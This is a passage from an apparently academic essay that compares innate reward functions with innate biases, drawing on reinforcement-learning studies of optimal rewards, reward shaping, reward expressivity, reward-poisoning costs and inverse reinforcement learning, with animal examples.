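These rewards don't meet even the weakest standard for matching the original reward, which is having the same optimal policy. They improve the score because the learner will never reach the optimal policy anyway.

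### Rewards for an agent with a poor model

A longer life would solve the fishing agent's problem, but some limitations remain however long an agent lives. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) studied agents that plan. Each agent counts how often an action in one state leads to another state, uses these counts to model the world, and chooses the action with the best predicted future.

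In the hidden-food experiment, a simulated bird lived in a grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and when the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two. The bird could see the worm only when standing on it. It couldn't remember which corridors it had checked, and it planned as if its current view contained everything relevant.

The bird's reward had two parts, one for eating and one for doing something it hadn't done lately in the same place. The second part, recency, was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action there. Repeating an action immediately scores 0, and repeating it after ten steps scores 0.9. The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for recency, so most of the reward came from recency.

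The next two experiments tested a different limitation. In the Dark Room, the bird could not tell apart two neighbouring squares in the middle of the grid. In the Windy world, a fan blew it away from the worm, but its model assumed that its movements had nothing to do with where the worm was. The table gives the average number of worms eaten per step:

| Agent | Hidden food | Dark Room | Windy |
|---|---|---|---|
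| Random behaviour | 0.0060 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Reward for eating only | 0.0000086 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best reward found | 0.0745 | 0.0895 | 0.0806 |
| Comparison agent | 0.1153 | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

In the hidden-food world, the bird rewarded only for eating averaged fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps, far worse than a bird that moved at random. Its model kept predicting food where it had found food before, and the bird got stuck. With the recency reward, the bird searched the corridors systematically and earned about 65% as much as the comparison agent, which kept track of where it had looked. The benefit may take time to build up, since a bird with the same weights earned only about 0.041 per step in Singh and colleagues' simulated lives of 10,000 steps.

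The bird can search systematically without remembering where it has looked because its reward system has to record when it last took each action. The bird consults its reward function whenever it plans, so this record affects its choices. Information about colour could reach the colour-blind forager in the same way. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the limit on missing distinctions, although it seems to.

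In the Dark Room, the bird rewarded only for eating kept entering and leaving on the same side because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. Sorg and colleagues added a penalty for places where the model was wrong. This penalty must not count ordinary bad luck as model error. If a move succeeds 90% of the time and the model correctly predicts this, the error is 0.1 after each success and −0.9 after each failure, which averages to zero. The reward system therefore squared a running average of the errors, so that only persistent errors counted for much. It also gave a small bonus for rarely tried actions, since a newborn bird's model is poor everywhere and the penalty alone might stop it from exploring.

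With this reward, the bird learned to take the long way around the dark room. It scored 0.0895, very close to the 0.0903 of the comparison agent, which was the best agent that avoids the room. Sorg and colleagues do not report the score of an agent that can find its way through the room, so we can't tell how much of the loss the reward recovered.

The same reward also worked in more than one world. The weights tuned for the Dark Room earned 0.0782 in the Windy world, more than twice as much as a reward only for eating. A single set of rounded weights did nearly as well as the best weights in both worlds. This gives some support to the idea that genes could supply such a reward, because a penalty for persistent surprise doesn't require knowing in advance which places will be surprising. Sorg expects rewards to carry over well in general, because a planner works out new behaviour from its model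 of each new world, but two small grids are only weak evidence for that.

### When a better reward adds nothing

In another experiment, Sorg and colleagues let the bird see the worm but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. With no planning, it acted randomly, whatever its reward. With eight steps or more, it could always see a way to the worm, so the reward for eating was enough. Between these extremes, the recency reward helped a lot, in some cases as much as two or more extra steps of planning.

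A learner's representation of its situation can also be too crude for a reward to help. In Acrobot, a standard control problem, a program swings a two-part arm by applying force at the middle joint, and has to lift the tip above a line as quickly as possible. The program was a Q-learner that divided each angle and speed into k ranges, using many overlapping sets of ranges, and treated all values within a range alike. The usual reward is −1 for every step until the tip is high enough. The best alternative reward was roughly h − 0.1, where h is the tip's height on a scale from −1 to 1 and the line is at 0.5.

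This reward improved learning over 50 attempts at every resolution except the coarsest (k = 2), where the learner's estimates were too crude to use the information about height. At many of the other resolutions, changing the reward helped more than changing the resolution.

The height reward also works better for this learner than it would for a perfect one. An agent that could hold the tip at a height of 0.3 would earn 0.2 at every step until it finished, so it would have a reason not to finish. The reward works because this learner reaches the line before it discovers that strategy.

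### Judging the end of a search

Planners that can look only a few steps ahead often have another aid, a way to score the situations where their search stops. Chess programs use this method, which Claude Shannon described in 1950. An animal might have an inborn equivalent, such as a sense of how safe a place is that it uses when it imagines being there.

This inborn judgement does reduce to reward, as Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, proved. Let L(s) be the judged value of state s, and suppose the planner looks H steps ahead from s₀. If U is the discounted reward along a plan, the planner values the plan at

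U + γᴴL(s_H)

Now remove the judgement and add the potential-based shaping reward γL(s′) − L(s) to each step instead. The intermediate terms cancel, as they did for Q-learning, and the plan is worth

U + γᴴL(s_H) − L(s₀)

Every plan starts from the same s₀, so the last term is a constant and doesn't affect which plan is best. Sorg and colleagues note that it might still affect some approximate planners, but it doesn't affect the ones they studied.

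A general reward can express preferences that no judgement of the final state can. Suppose a monkey can reach a fruit tree, s₃, from its nest, s₁, either along a cliff edge, s₂, or through a meadow, s₄. Neither route has any reward of its own. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potentials be 0.5 for the nest, 2 for the cliff, −1 for the meadow and 1 for the tree. The extra rewards are then:

| Route | First step | Second step | Discounted total |
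|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 0.9 × 2 − 0.5 = 1.3 | 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1 | 1.3 − 0.99 = 0.31 |
| Meadow | 0.9 × (−1) − 0.5 = −1.4 | 0.9 × 1 + 1 = 1.9 | −1.4 + 1.71 = 0.31 |

The totals are equal for any choice of potentials, because each is γ²L(s₃) − L(s₁). A plain reward of −1 for stepping onto the cliff edge, however, gives the cliff route −1 and the meadow route 0. General rewards can therefore depend on the path, while a potential or a final judgement depends only on where the path begins and ends.

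This extra freedom doesn't help a planner whose only limitation is how far it looks, because such a planner already chooses perfectly if L gives the true value of every state. It helps when the planner also makes mistakes during the search, as it will if it samples a few possible outcomes instead of considering them all. Suppose two actions each lead to 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both are worth 0.5, but a planner that samples each once and takes the higher result will get 1 three times out of four, so its estimate will average 0.75. Such errors arise at every level of the search, so a correction at the end can't remove them all.

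Sorg and colleagues tested this in random five-by-five mazes with eight pits, where falling into a pit sent the agent back to the start. The agents learned their rewards as they acted. After each action, the program calculated how a small change in each reward number would have changed the probability of that action. It then adjusted the numbers in the direction that led to reaching the goal more often.

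With two samples per action, general rewards beat learned evaluations of the final state at every planning depth and brought the agents close to the best possible behaviour. Even agents that used the true value of every state did worse when they applied it at the end of a three-step search than after one step, because more sampling errors accumulated in the deeper search. The pattern was similar for UCT, a planner that samples whole sequences of actions.

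The general reward in these mazes had a separate number for every combination of state, action and next state, and each agent learned its own set of numbers for one maze. Genes couldn't supply such numbers for a maze that no ancestor had seen. The advantage also depends on how far ahead the planner looks. In Sorg's later tests on Othello, general rewards did better than potential-based ones when the planner, UCT, looked 16 moves ahead, but not when it looked 2 or 32.

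### Counting the cost of finding the reward

Most of these comparisons leave out the work of finding the reward. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) call it weak mitigation when a better reward exists, however hard it is to find. Strong mitigation requires that an agent using part of its limited computing to find a good reward outperform one that uses all of it to plan with the original reward.

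One experiment used agents with two parts, a critic that searches for good rewards and an actor that plans with whatever reward the critic chooses. In a small foraging world, the two-part agent did better than a simple planner using the original reward when it had less than about 0.22 milliseconds for each decision. With more time, it was better to keep the original reward and plan further ahead. The simple planner behaved perfectly once it could look 11 steps ahead, so a better reward could not improve it.

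In Othello, learning a reward nearly doubled the time per move for the largest search tested, but agents that learned a reward and used smaller searches beat ordinary agents that took as long to move. The learned reward was a sum of weights for the squares each side held. Each agent played 30,000 games per trial against one fixed opponent, so the reward may have helped partly by exploiting that opponent's weaknesses.

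A critic that chose one reward for all situations did badly in a task where a taxi had to collect and deliver a passenger. When there was little time per decision, a critic that chose a different reward in each situation did much better than ordinary planning, in effect by setting the actor a series of easier goals. This advantage disappeared when the actor also had to learn its model of the world, possibly because the critic was then guiding an actor that kept changing.

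Weak mitigation may be the more relevant standard for inborn rewards, because natural selection searches for them over many generations and each animal inherits the result. Strong mitigation matters for rewards that an animal would have to discover within its own lifetime.

### The same score by different means

These experiments are good evidence that reward can compensate for a limited learner. They date from 2009 to 2012 and mostly use very small worlds, but the principle doesn't depend on the size of the world. Whenever an agent can't make the best use of the original reward, a different reward may lead it to do better. How much better depends on the limitation, and at the extremes changing the reward doesn't help.

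Recovering a lost score is still different from replacing an innate bias. Samuelson and Swinkels, whose work Sorg cites as an influence, argue that people fear even snakes they know to be harmless because evolution has made up for our poor ability to tell snakes apart. (The evidence that the fear persists despite this knowledge is mixed.) A monkey that finds every snake unpleasant may live as long as one born able to recognize venomous species, but only the second will eat fruit that lies beside a harmless snake.

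The difference can become much larger when the world changes. Suppose a rockfall blocks the long way around the Dark Room. A bird that can tell the two dark squares apart walks through the room, but a bird with the penalty for surprise has to cross a place it dislikes and still can't navigate, so it may stop eating. If the hidden worm started reappearing in the same corridor every time, a bird that kept track of its food could learn to wait there, while a bird rewarded mainly for recency would probably keep searching all three corridors.

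## Writing any behaviour into a reward and what it costs

A learner whose reward restores its score may still behave quite differently from an animal with the innate bias. To get the same behaviour, we can reward each action that the biased animal would take. This works for almost any behaviour, so it tells us little about the bias, and it can take a lot of resources.

### Paying for every correct action

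Let π† be the policy we want the learner to end up with, and let π†(s) be the one action it takes in state s. The reward is

R′(s, a) = 1 if a = π†(s), and 0 otherwise

Suppose life goes on indefinitely and the discount factor γ is below 1. No policy can earn more than 1 per step, so no policy's discounted total can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 1/(1 − γ). The target policy earns this maximum from every state. A policy that takes a different action in state s with probability p earns p less on average on that step, and it can't make up the loss later because the target already earns the maximum at every step. So the target is the only policy that is optimal from every state.

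When γ is 0.9, the optimal Q-value in any state is 10 for the correct action and 9 for every other action. The proof doesn't depend on where the actions lead, so the same reward works in every environment with these states and actions.

If episodes can end, the reward needs a small correction. Suppose the target policy eats a fruit, which ends the episode, but the monkey could instead wander onto a path where the target policy would take ten more steps. Eating earns 1. Wandering off earns nothing at first and then 1 on each of the next ten steps, for a discounted total of about 5.9, so the monkey earns more by leaving the fruit. A reward of 0 for the correct action and −1 for any other fixes this, because the target policy then earns 0 from every state and any policy that makes mistakes earns less.

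The target has to take one definite action in each state. If it goes left half the time and right half the time, rewarding both actions equally makes every mixture optimal, including always going left. (The reward β log π₀ for an innate policy could specify a mixture, but only together with an entropy bonus.)

The learner must also be able to represent the target policy. If we reward the colour-blind forager for eating red fruit and leaving green fruit, it still can't do both.

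Finally, the learner has to learn the policy. A tabular Q-learner will do so if it keeps trying every action in every state, but in a large world that can take longer than a lifetime.

### A reward that contains the answer

When these conditions hold, a reward can reproduce the final behaviour produced by any innate influence. But the proof works equally well for a monkey that avoids snakes, one that seeks them out, and one that turns around three times before every meal, because it uses no facts about attention, plasticity or anything else that produced the behaviour. We have to know the final behaviour before we can write the reward, and the learner only copies it.

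The same information would have to be in the genes. The right reward depends on whether the chick adopts a hen or a person, as it does with closing the chick's plasticity window. A single reward that works in both cases has to record what the chick saw first, so the reward system is then doing the imprinting.

The behaviour an animal learns from its surroundings depends on both its learning machinery and where it grew up, but its genes encode only the machinery.

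### Habits that no fixed reward describes

An innate mechanism may also allow several policies while ruling out mixtures of them. Suppose a chick meets two hens, A and B, every morning and every evening, whatever it did before. It can adopt either hen, but must then follow the same one both times. A plasticity window that closes after the first choice would have this effect.

Suppose the reward depends only on the time of day and which hen the chick follows. Let a₁ and b₁ be the rewards for following A and B in the morning, and a₂ and b₂ the discounted rewards for following them in the evening. A loyal chick earns a₁ + a₂ or b₁ + b₂, and a chick that switches earns a₁ + b₂ or b₁ + a₂. Each pair of totals adds up to a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂, so the reward cannot make both loyal policies better than both switching ones.

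In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. A Markov reward depends on the current state and action, and perhaps on the next state, but not on earlier history. They found such tasks of three kinds: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of actions. Their simplest example is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, and no Markov reward makes these four better than all others.

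These cases are fairly common, at least in small artificial worlds. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, mostly for environments with four states and three actions, and checked whether any reward made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward, and these sets were more common when their policies were less alike. More sets had a suitable reward when the acceptable policies only had to be better than the rest and didn't have to be equally good. The sums above show that no reward meets even this weaker requirement for the chick.

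Abel and colleagues also found that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. The reward for copying one definite policy avoids this problem, as the proof above shows, provided we judge policies from every state. Abel and colleagues judge them from a fixed starting state, so two policies can tie if they differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Such ties hardly matter for an animal.

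A reward can express the chick's loyalty if the state includes which hen it followed that morning. A reward of 1 for following the same hen in the evening then makes exactly the loyal policies optimal. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a similar result for the reverse case, where an agent should take different actions in two states. No Markov reward can express that ranking of policies, but a reward machine can, because it adds a small memory to the reward.

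### Dividing time evenly

Some goals concern how an animal divides its time. Suppose a monkey can go to either of two feeding patches each day and should visit both equally often, so that neither runs out. If visiting one patch earns a higher reward, the best policy is to go there every day. If the rewards are equal, going to the same patch every day is as good as alternating.

Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, studied goals of this kind, which they define as convex functions of how often the agent takes each action in each state. They proved that some of these goals have no equivalent fixed reward. Any fixed reward has at least one optimal policy without randomness, but spreading visits as evenly as possible may require a random policy.

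Zahavy and colleagues solve this by letting the reward change as the agent learns. The monkey's reward for a patch would rise as its past visits there became rarer. The monkey would keep switching to the patch it had used less, and its average use would approach an even split. Each policy along the way may still be completely one-sided, because only the average of the policies is guaranteed to approach the goal. This reward depends on a record of what the animal has done, as did the recency reward that made a simulated bird search three corridors in turn.

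### The cost in experience

Even when a reward makes the right policy optimal, the learner may take a very long time to find it. Research on reward tampering gives some idea of how long. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020), an attacker tries to make a Q-learner adopt a policy of the attacker's choosing by changing each reward by up to a fixed limit.

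One test used a row of five squares with a goal at the right-hand end. The agent received a reward of -0.1 for each move and 1 for reaching the goal. The attacker wanted the agent to walk into the wall whenever it was in the leftmost square. With reward changes of up to 0.2 that depended only on the agent's state and action, the agent's policy differed from the target for about 9,430 of 100,000 steps. With changes of up to 1 that also depended on the agent's current Q-values, the policy differed for about 30.

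That comparison is unfair because the limits differed. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 2 for both kinds of attack and varied the length of the row from 3 to 12 squares. The cost of the best fixed rewards they found grew roughly exponentially with length, while the cost of the learner-dependent rewards grew in proportion to it. Their search may have missed a better fixed reward. When the limit was 0.1, learner-dependent rewards did no better than fixed ones.

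The fast attack steers the agent to each target state in turn, beginning with the one farthest from the start. It temporarily rewards the moves that lead there. Once the agent arrives often enough, the attack rewards the desired action there just enough to overtake the other actions, then moves on to the next target. A fixed reward can't do this, because the same move may need to be encouraged early in learning and discouraged later.

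If the limit on the attacker's changes to the reward is low enough, the agent eventually learns its original best policy whatever the attacker does. A change of up to Δ per step can raise or lower a Q-value by at most Δ/(1 − γ) in the long run. If the best action's Q-value exceeds every other action's by more than twice that amount in every state, the attacker can't make another action look better. In the row of five squares, this margin protected the agent against changes below 0.0069. An innate reward that is weak compared with an animal's other rewards may likewise have no effect on what the animal ends up doing, even if the reward depends on everything the animal has learned.

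### What a perfect teacher could do

Much the same group of researchers also looked at rewards from a teacher's point of view. In *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*, Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2020) ask how many steps the best possible teacher needs to give a Q-learner a chosen policy. The teacher always knows the learner's Q-values and can give rewards of any size. The table shows the number of steps in the worst case:

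| What the teacher controls | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the learner's actions | S |
| Everything except the learner's actions | S(A − 1) |
| Rewards, and which of the possible outcomes occurs | About SAH × [1/(1 − ε)]ᴰ |
| Rewards only | About SAH × [1/((1 − ε)p)]ᴰ |

S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the length of an episode. The learner acts at random with probability ε. D is the number of steps to the state that is hardest to reach, and p is the probability of the least likely possible outcome. The last two rows give only growth rates.

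With 10 states and 3 actions, the teacher in the first row needs 10 steps and the one in the second row needs 20. For the other teachers, suppose the hardest state to reach is ten steps away, each correct action succeeds half the time, and the learner acts at random 10% of the time. A teacher who can pick the outcomes needs about 2.9 attempts on average to get the learner there once. A teacher who controls only rewards needs about 2,900, and each failure can use up a whole episode.

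No reward can reduce that number, because the learner in this calculation already prefers the right action at every step, and its failures come from chance and its random actions. If every state is reasonably easy to reach, the number grows only in proportion to SAH, and a good teacher can instruct even a simple learner that would never find the policy on its own.

Zhang and colleagues describe the last row as the number of steps learning takes under optimal reward shaping. Shaping by genes would probably take more, since genes can't adjust rewards to an individual animal's Q-values. Teaching takes no steps if the learner's starting Q-values already favour the target policy. Likewise, an animal born with the right responses needs no experience to acquire them, however hard the relevant situations are to reach. For an animal that rarely meets snakes, this may be a stronger reason to inherit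 its response to them than any limit on what reward can express.

Learning from demonstration also takes less experience than learning from reward. If a teacher can show the right action in any state, the learner needs only one example per state, while a learner with rewards has to try the actions to find out which is best. The program that learned about gaze from mover events had a similar advantage over the simulated infant that learned from reward.

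### The cost of writing the reward down

Suppose a gene makes colour register 1.73 times as strongly as other cues, which triples colour's associability. The gene has to specify one number, and seven bits are enough to set it to within about 1%.

We could get the same final behaviour by listing the action to reward in every situation. If situations differ in 20 yes-or-no features and the monkey has two actions, the list needs one bit for each of 1,048,576 situations. With 33 features, it needs about 8.6 billion bits. A monkey's genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, so it could hold only about 6 billion bits, even if it stored nothing else. The list would also give only the final behaviour, and only in one kind of environment.

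The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a reward doesn't have to be a list. "−1 for anything with scales" covers many situations in a few words. The reward system could also contain a working copy of the biased learner and reward whatever the copy would do. Its description would then be only a little longer than that of the biased learner. But the animal would have to grow and feed a second learner to supply rewards to the first, when a slightly stronger connection from the eye would have been enough.

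A short description of a reward can also leave out most of the work of specifying it. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) points out that the program that mastered the board game Go received 1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 otherwise. Applying this reward requires deciding who has won, which is complicated enough in Go that programs need a particular set of rules for it. A program that played the video game Dota received a weighted sum of many signals chosen by experts. When its makers rewarded it only for winning and losing, it learned about ten times as slowly.

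In the racing game Gran Turismo, a program rewarded for progress around the track learned to follow a fast opponent without risking a collision. The designers saw this and added a reward for overtaking. Natural selection can make similar corrections over many generations, but each one has to arise by mutation and then spread.

Genes also have to connect the reward to something in the brain. Cells in the eye and the early sensory pathways develop in predictable places and carry molecular markers, so a gene can strengthen their signals regardless of what the animal will learn. A concept such as "ripe fruit that another monkey has claimed" has no predictable location, which is why Turner doubted that genes can attach feelings to it directly. Strengthening the signal for colour affects every concept that later draws on colour, without any gene having to target those concepts.

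But a reward for seeing something simple is about as easy to connect as a change in attention, because the same detector can drive either one. The difficulty of connecting a reward to learned concepts is therefore an argument against elaborate rewards, such as the long list above, but not against innate rewards in general.

### What simulated evolution finds

Simulations show that evolution can find useful rewards and useful starting connections. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) evolved small programs that computed rewards for the hungry and thirsty animal in Singh and colleagues' grid. When the programs' only input was whether the animal was hungry or thirsty, evolution found a better reward than Singh and colleagues had found by searching 3,240 combinations, because it could use any numbers, not only those on their list. Adding the animal's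 position as an input improved the reward slightly.

He then added two or four irrelevant inputs with random values, which slowed progress relatively little. This suggests that evolution can find a useful reward without the relevant signals being picked out in advance, though a brain has far more than four irrelevant signals. Niekum notes that Ackley and Littman had already used evolution to search for reward functions in 1991, but analysed their results only as evolutionary biology.

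In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) let evolution change a network's starting weights. The networks had to learn which attributes belonged to which items, for example that a canary can fly. In each generation, every network trained briefly, and those that did best afterwards had the most offspring. The offspring inherited slightly altered copies of their parent's weights from before training, so nothing a parent had learned passed to them directly.

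After 4,000 generations of evolution, networks needed 148 passes through the data to learn the task, compared with 1,597 for networks with no evolutionary history. Yet before training, the evolved networks did no better than the first generation, and sometimes worse. The evolved weights sped up learning without containing the answers. No potential-based reward could reproduce this benefit, because it comes from how the weights respond to errors rather than from the starting estimates. In a separate pole-balancing test, evolved networks kept the pole up for about 5 of a possible 1,000 steps, no better than untrained ones. Midler and Pan Vazquez measured the gain in learning speed only on the first task, which trained networks with correct answers rather than rewards.

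Evolution could change only the reward in Niekum's experiment and only the starting weights in Midler and Pan Vazquez's. The feedback was also fixed in the simulation where attention evolved. A fairer test would put both the reward and the starting weights under genetic control and vary how much the world changes between generations.

Inherited rewards probably work best when the same things stay valuable but the way to get them changes. In the grid, the locations of food and water varied from life to life, so no inborn route could have stayed right for long, but relief from thirst was always useful. If the food had always been in the same corner, an inborn route to it would have saved the animal from learning one.

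### Inferring the reward from behaviour

Since we can write a reward for any policy, we can infer very little about an animal's reward from observing its policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalise this by describing an agent as a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy.

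Suppose a monkey always turns back when it sees a snake. Here are three explanations that fit perfectly, with what each predicts if an experimenter adds 2 to the reward for one of the actions:

| Reward | Planner | 2 added for going on | 2 added for turning back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for turning back, 0 for going on | Picks the highest reward | Goes on | Turns back |
| 0 for both | Turns back whatever the reward | Turns back | Turns back |
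| −1 for turning back, 0 for going on | Picks the lowest reward | Turns back | Goes on |

The first row is the reward, described at the start of this section, for copying a policy. In the second row, the behaviour is entirely innate and reward plays no part.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the odd ones if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any explanation that produces the policy must contain at least as much information as the policy, apart from a few short instructions. The explanations in the table contain the policy and almost nothing else, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. A realistic account of the monkey's wants, perceptions and mistakes would probably be longer. The argument is only partly formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming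 language, and one could invent a language in which the true explanation was the shortest.

Watching the animal in more environments helps identify its reward if we already know how it turns reward into behaviour. In a single environment, an observer can add a potential-based shaping reward to the inferred reward without changing the predicted behaviour. But if the reward can depend only on the state and action, an addition that leaves predicted behaviour unchanged in one environment usually changes it in another, where the same actions lead to different states. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that an observer who can choose where the actions lead needs only a small number of experiments to recover the reward as fully as theory allows.

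*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) found that observing an agent in two environments is typically enough to determine its reward up to a constant, if the environments differ in the right way and the agent's choices include a known amount of randomness. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that behaviour can't reveal how the reward depends on things the agent can't influence. For example, a monkey that hates rain but can do nothing about it may behave exactly like one that doesn't mind.

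If we don't know the planner, observing the agent in more environments may not help at all. An agent that minimises a reward behaves the same in every environment as one that maximises its negative. Defining reward as something that learning tends to increase rules out the first agent, but the observer has to assume that definition. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and argue that no amount of observed behaviour can supply them.

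Intervening on the animal can provide more information. The last two columns of the table together distinguish all three explanations, provided the experimenter can change the internal reward signal itself. Offering the monkey fruit wouldn't be enough, because we are also trying to find out how much it values fruit. The experiment in which weak dopamine stimulation reduced mice's licking and strong stimulation increased it was an attempt at this kind of test.

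To distinguish an innate dislike of snakes from an attention bias, an experimenter has to change what happens while the fear is forming. An animal that sees many snakes but never has a frightening experience near one should become wary only if the sight itself is punishing. To test the attention bias, the experimenter could frighten young animals while a snake and a flower are both in view, and make the flower move or flash for some of them so that it draws as much attention as the snake. If attention explains the fear, those animals should become about as afraid of the flower as of the snake.
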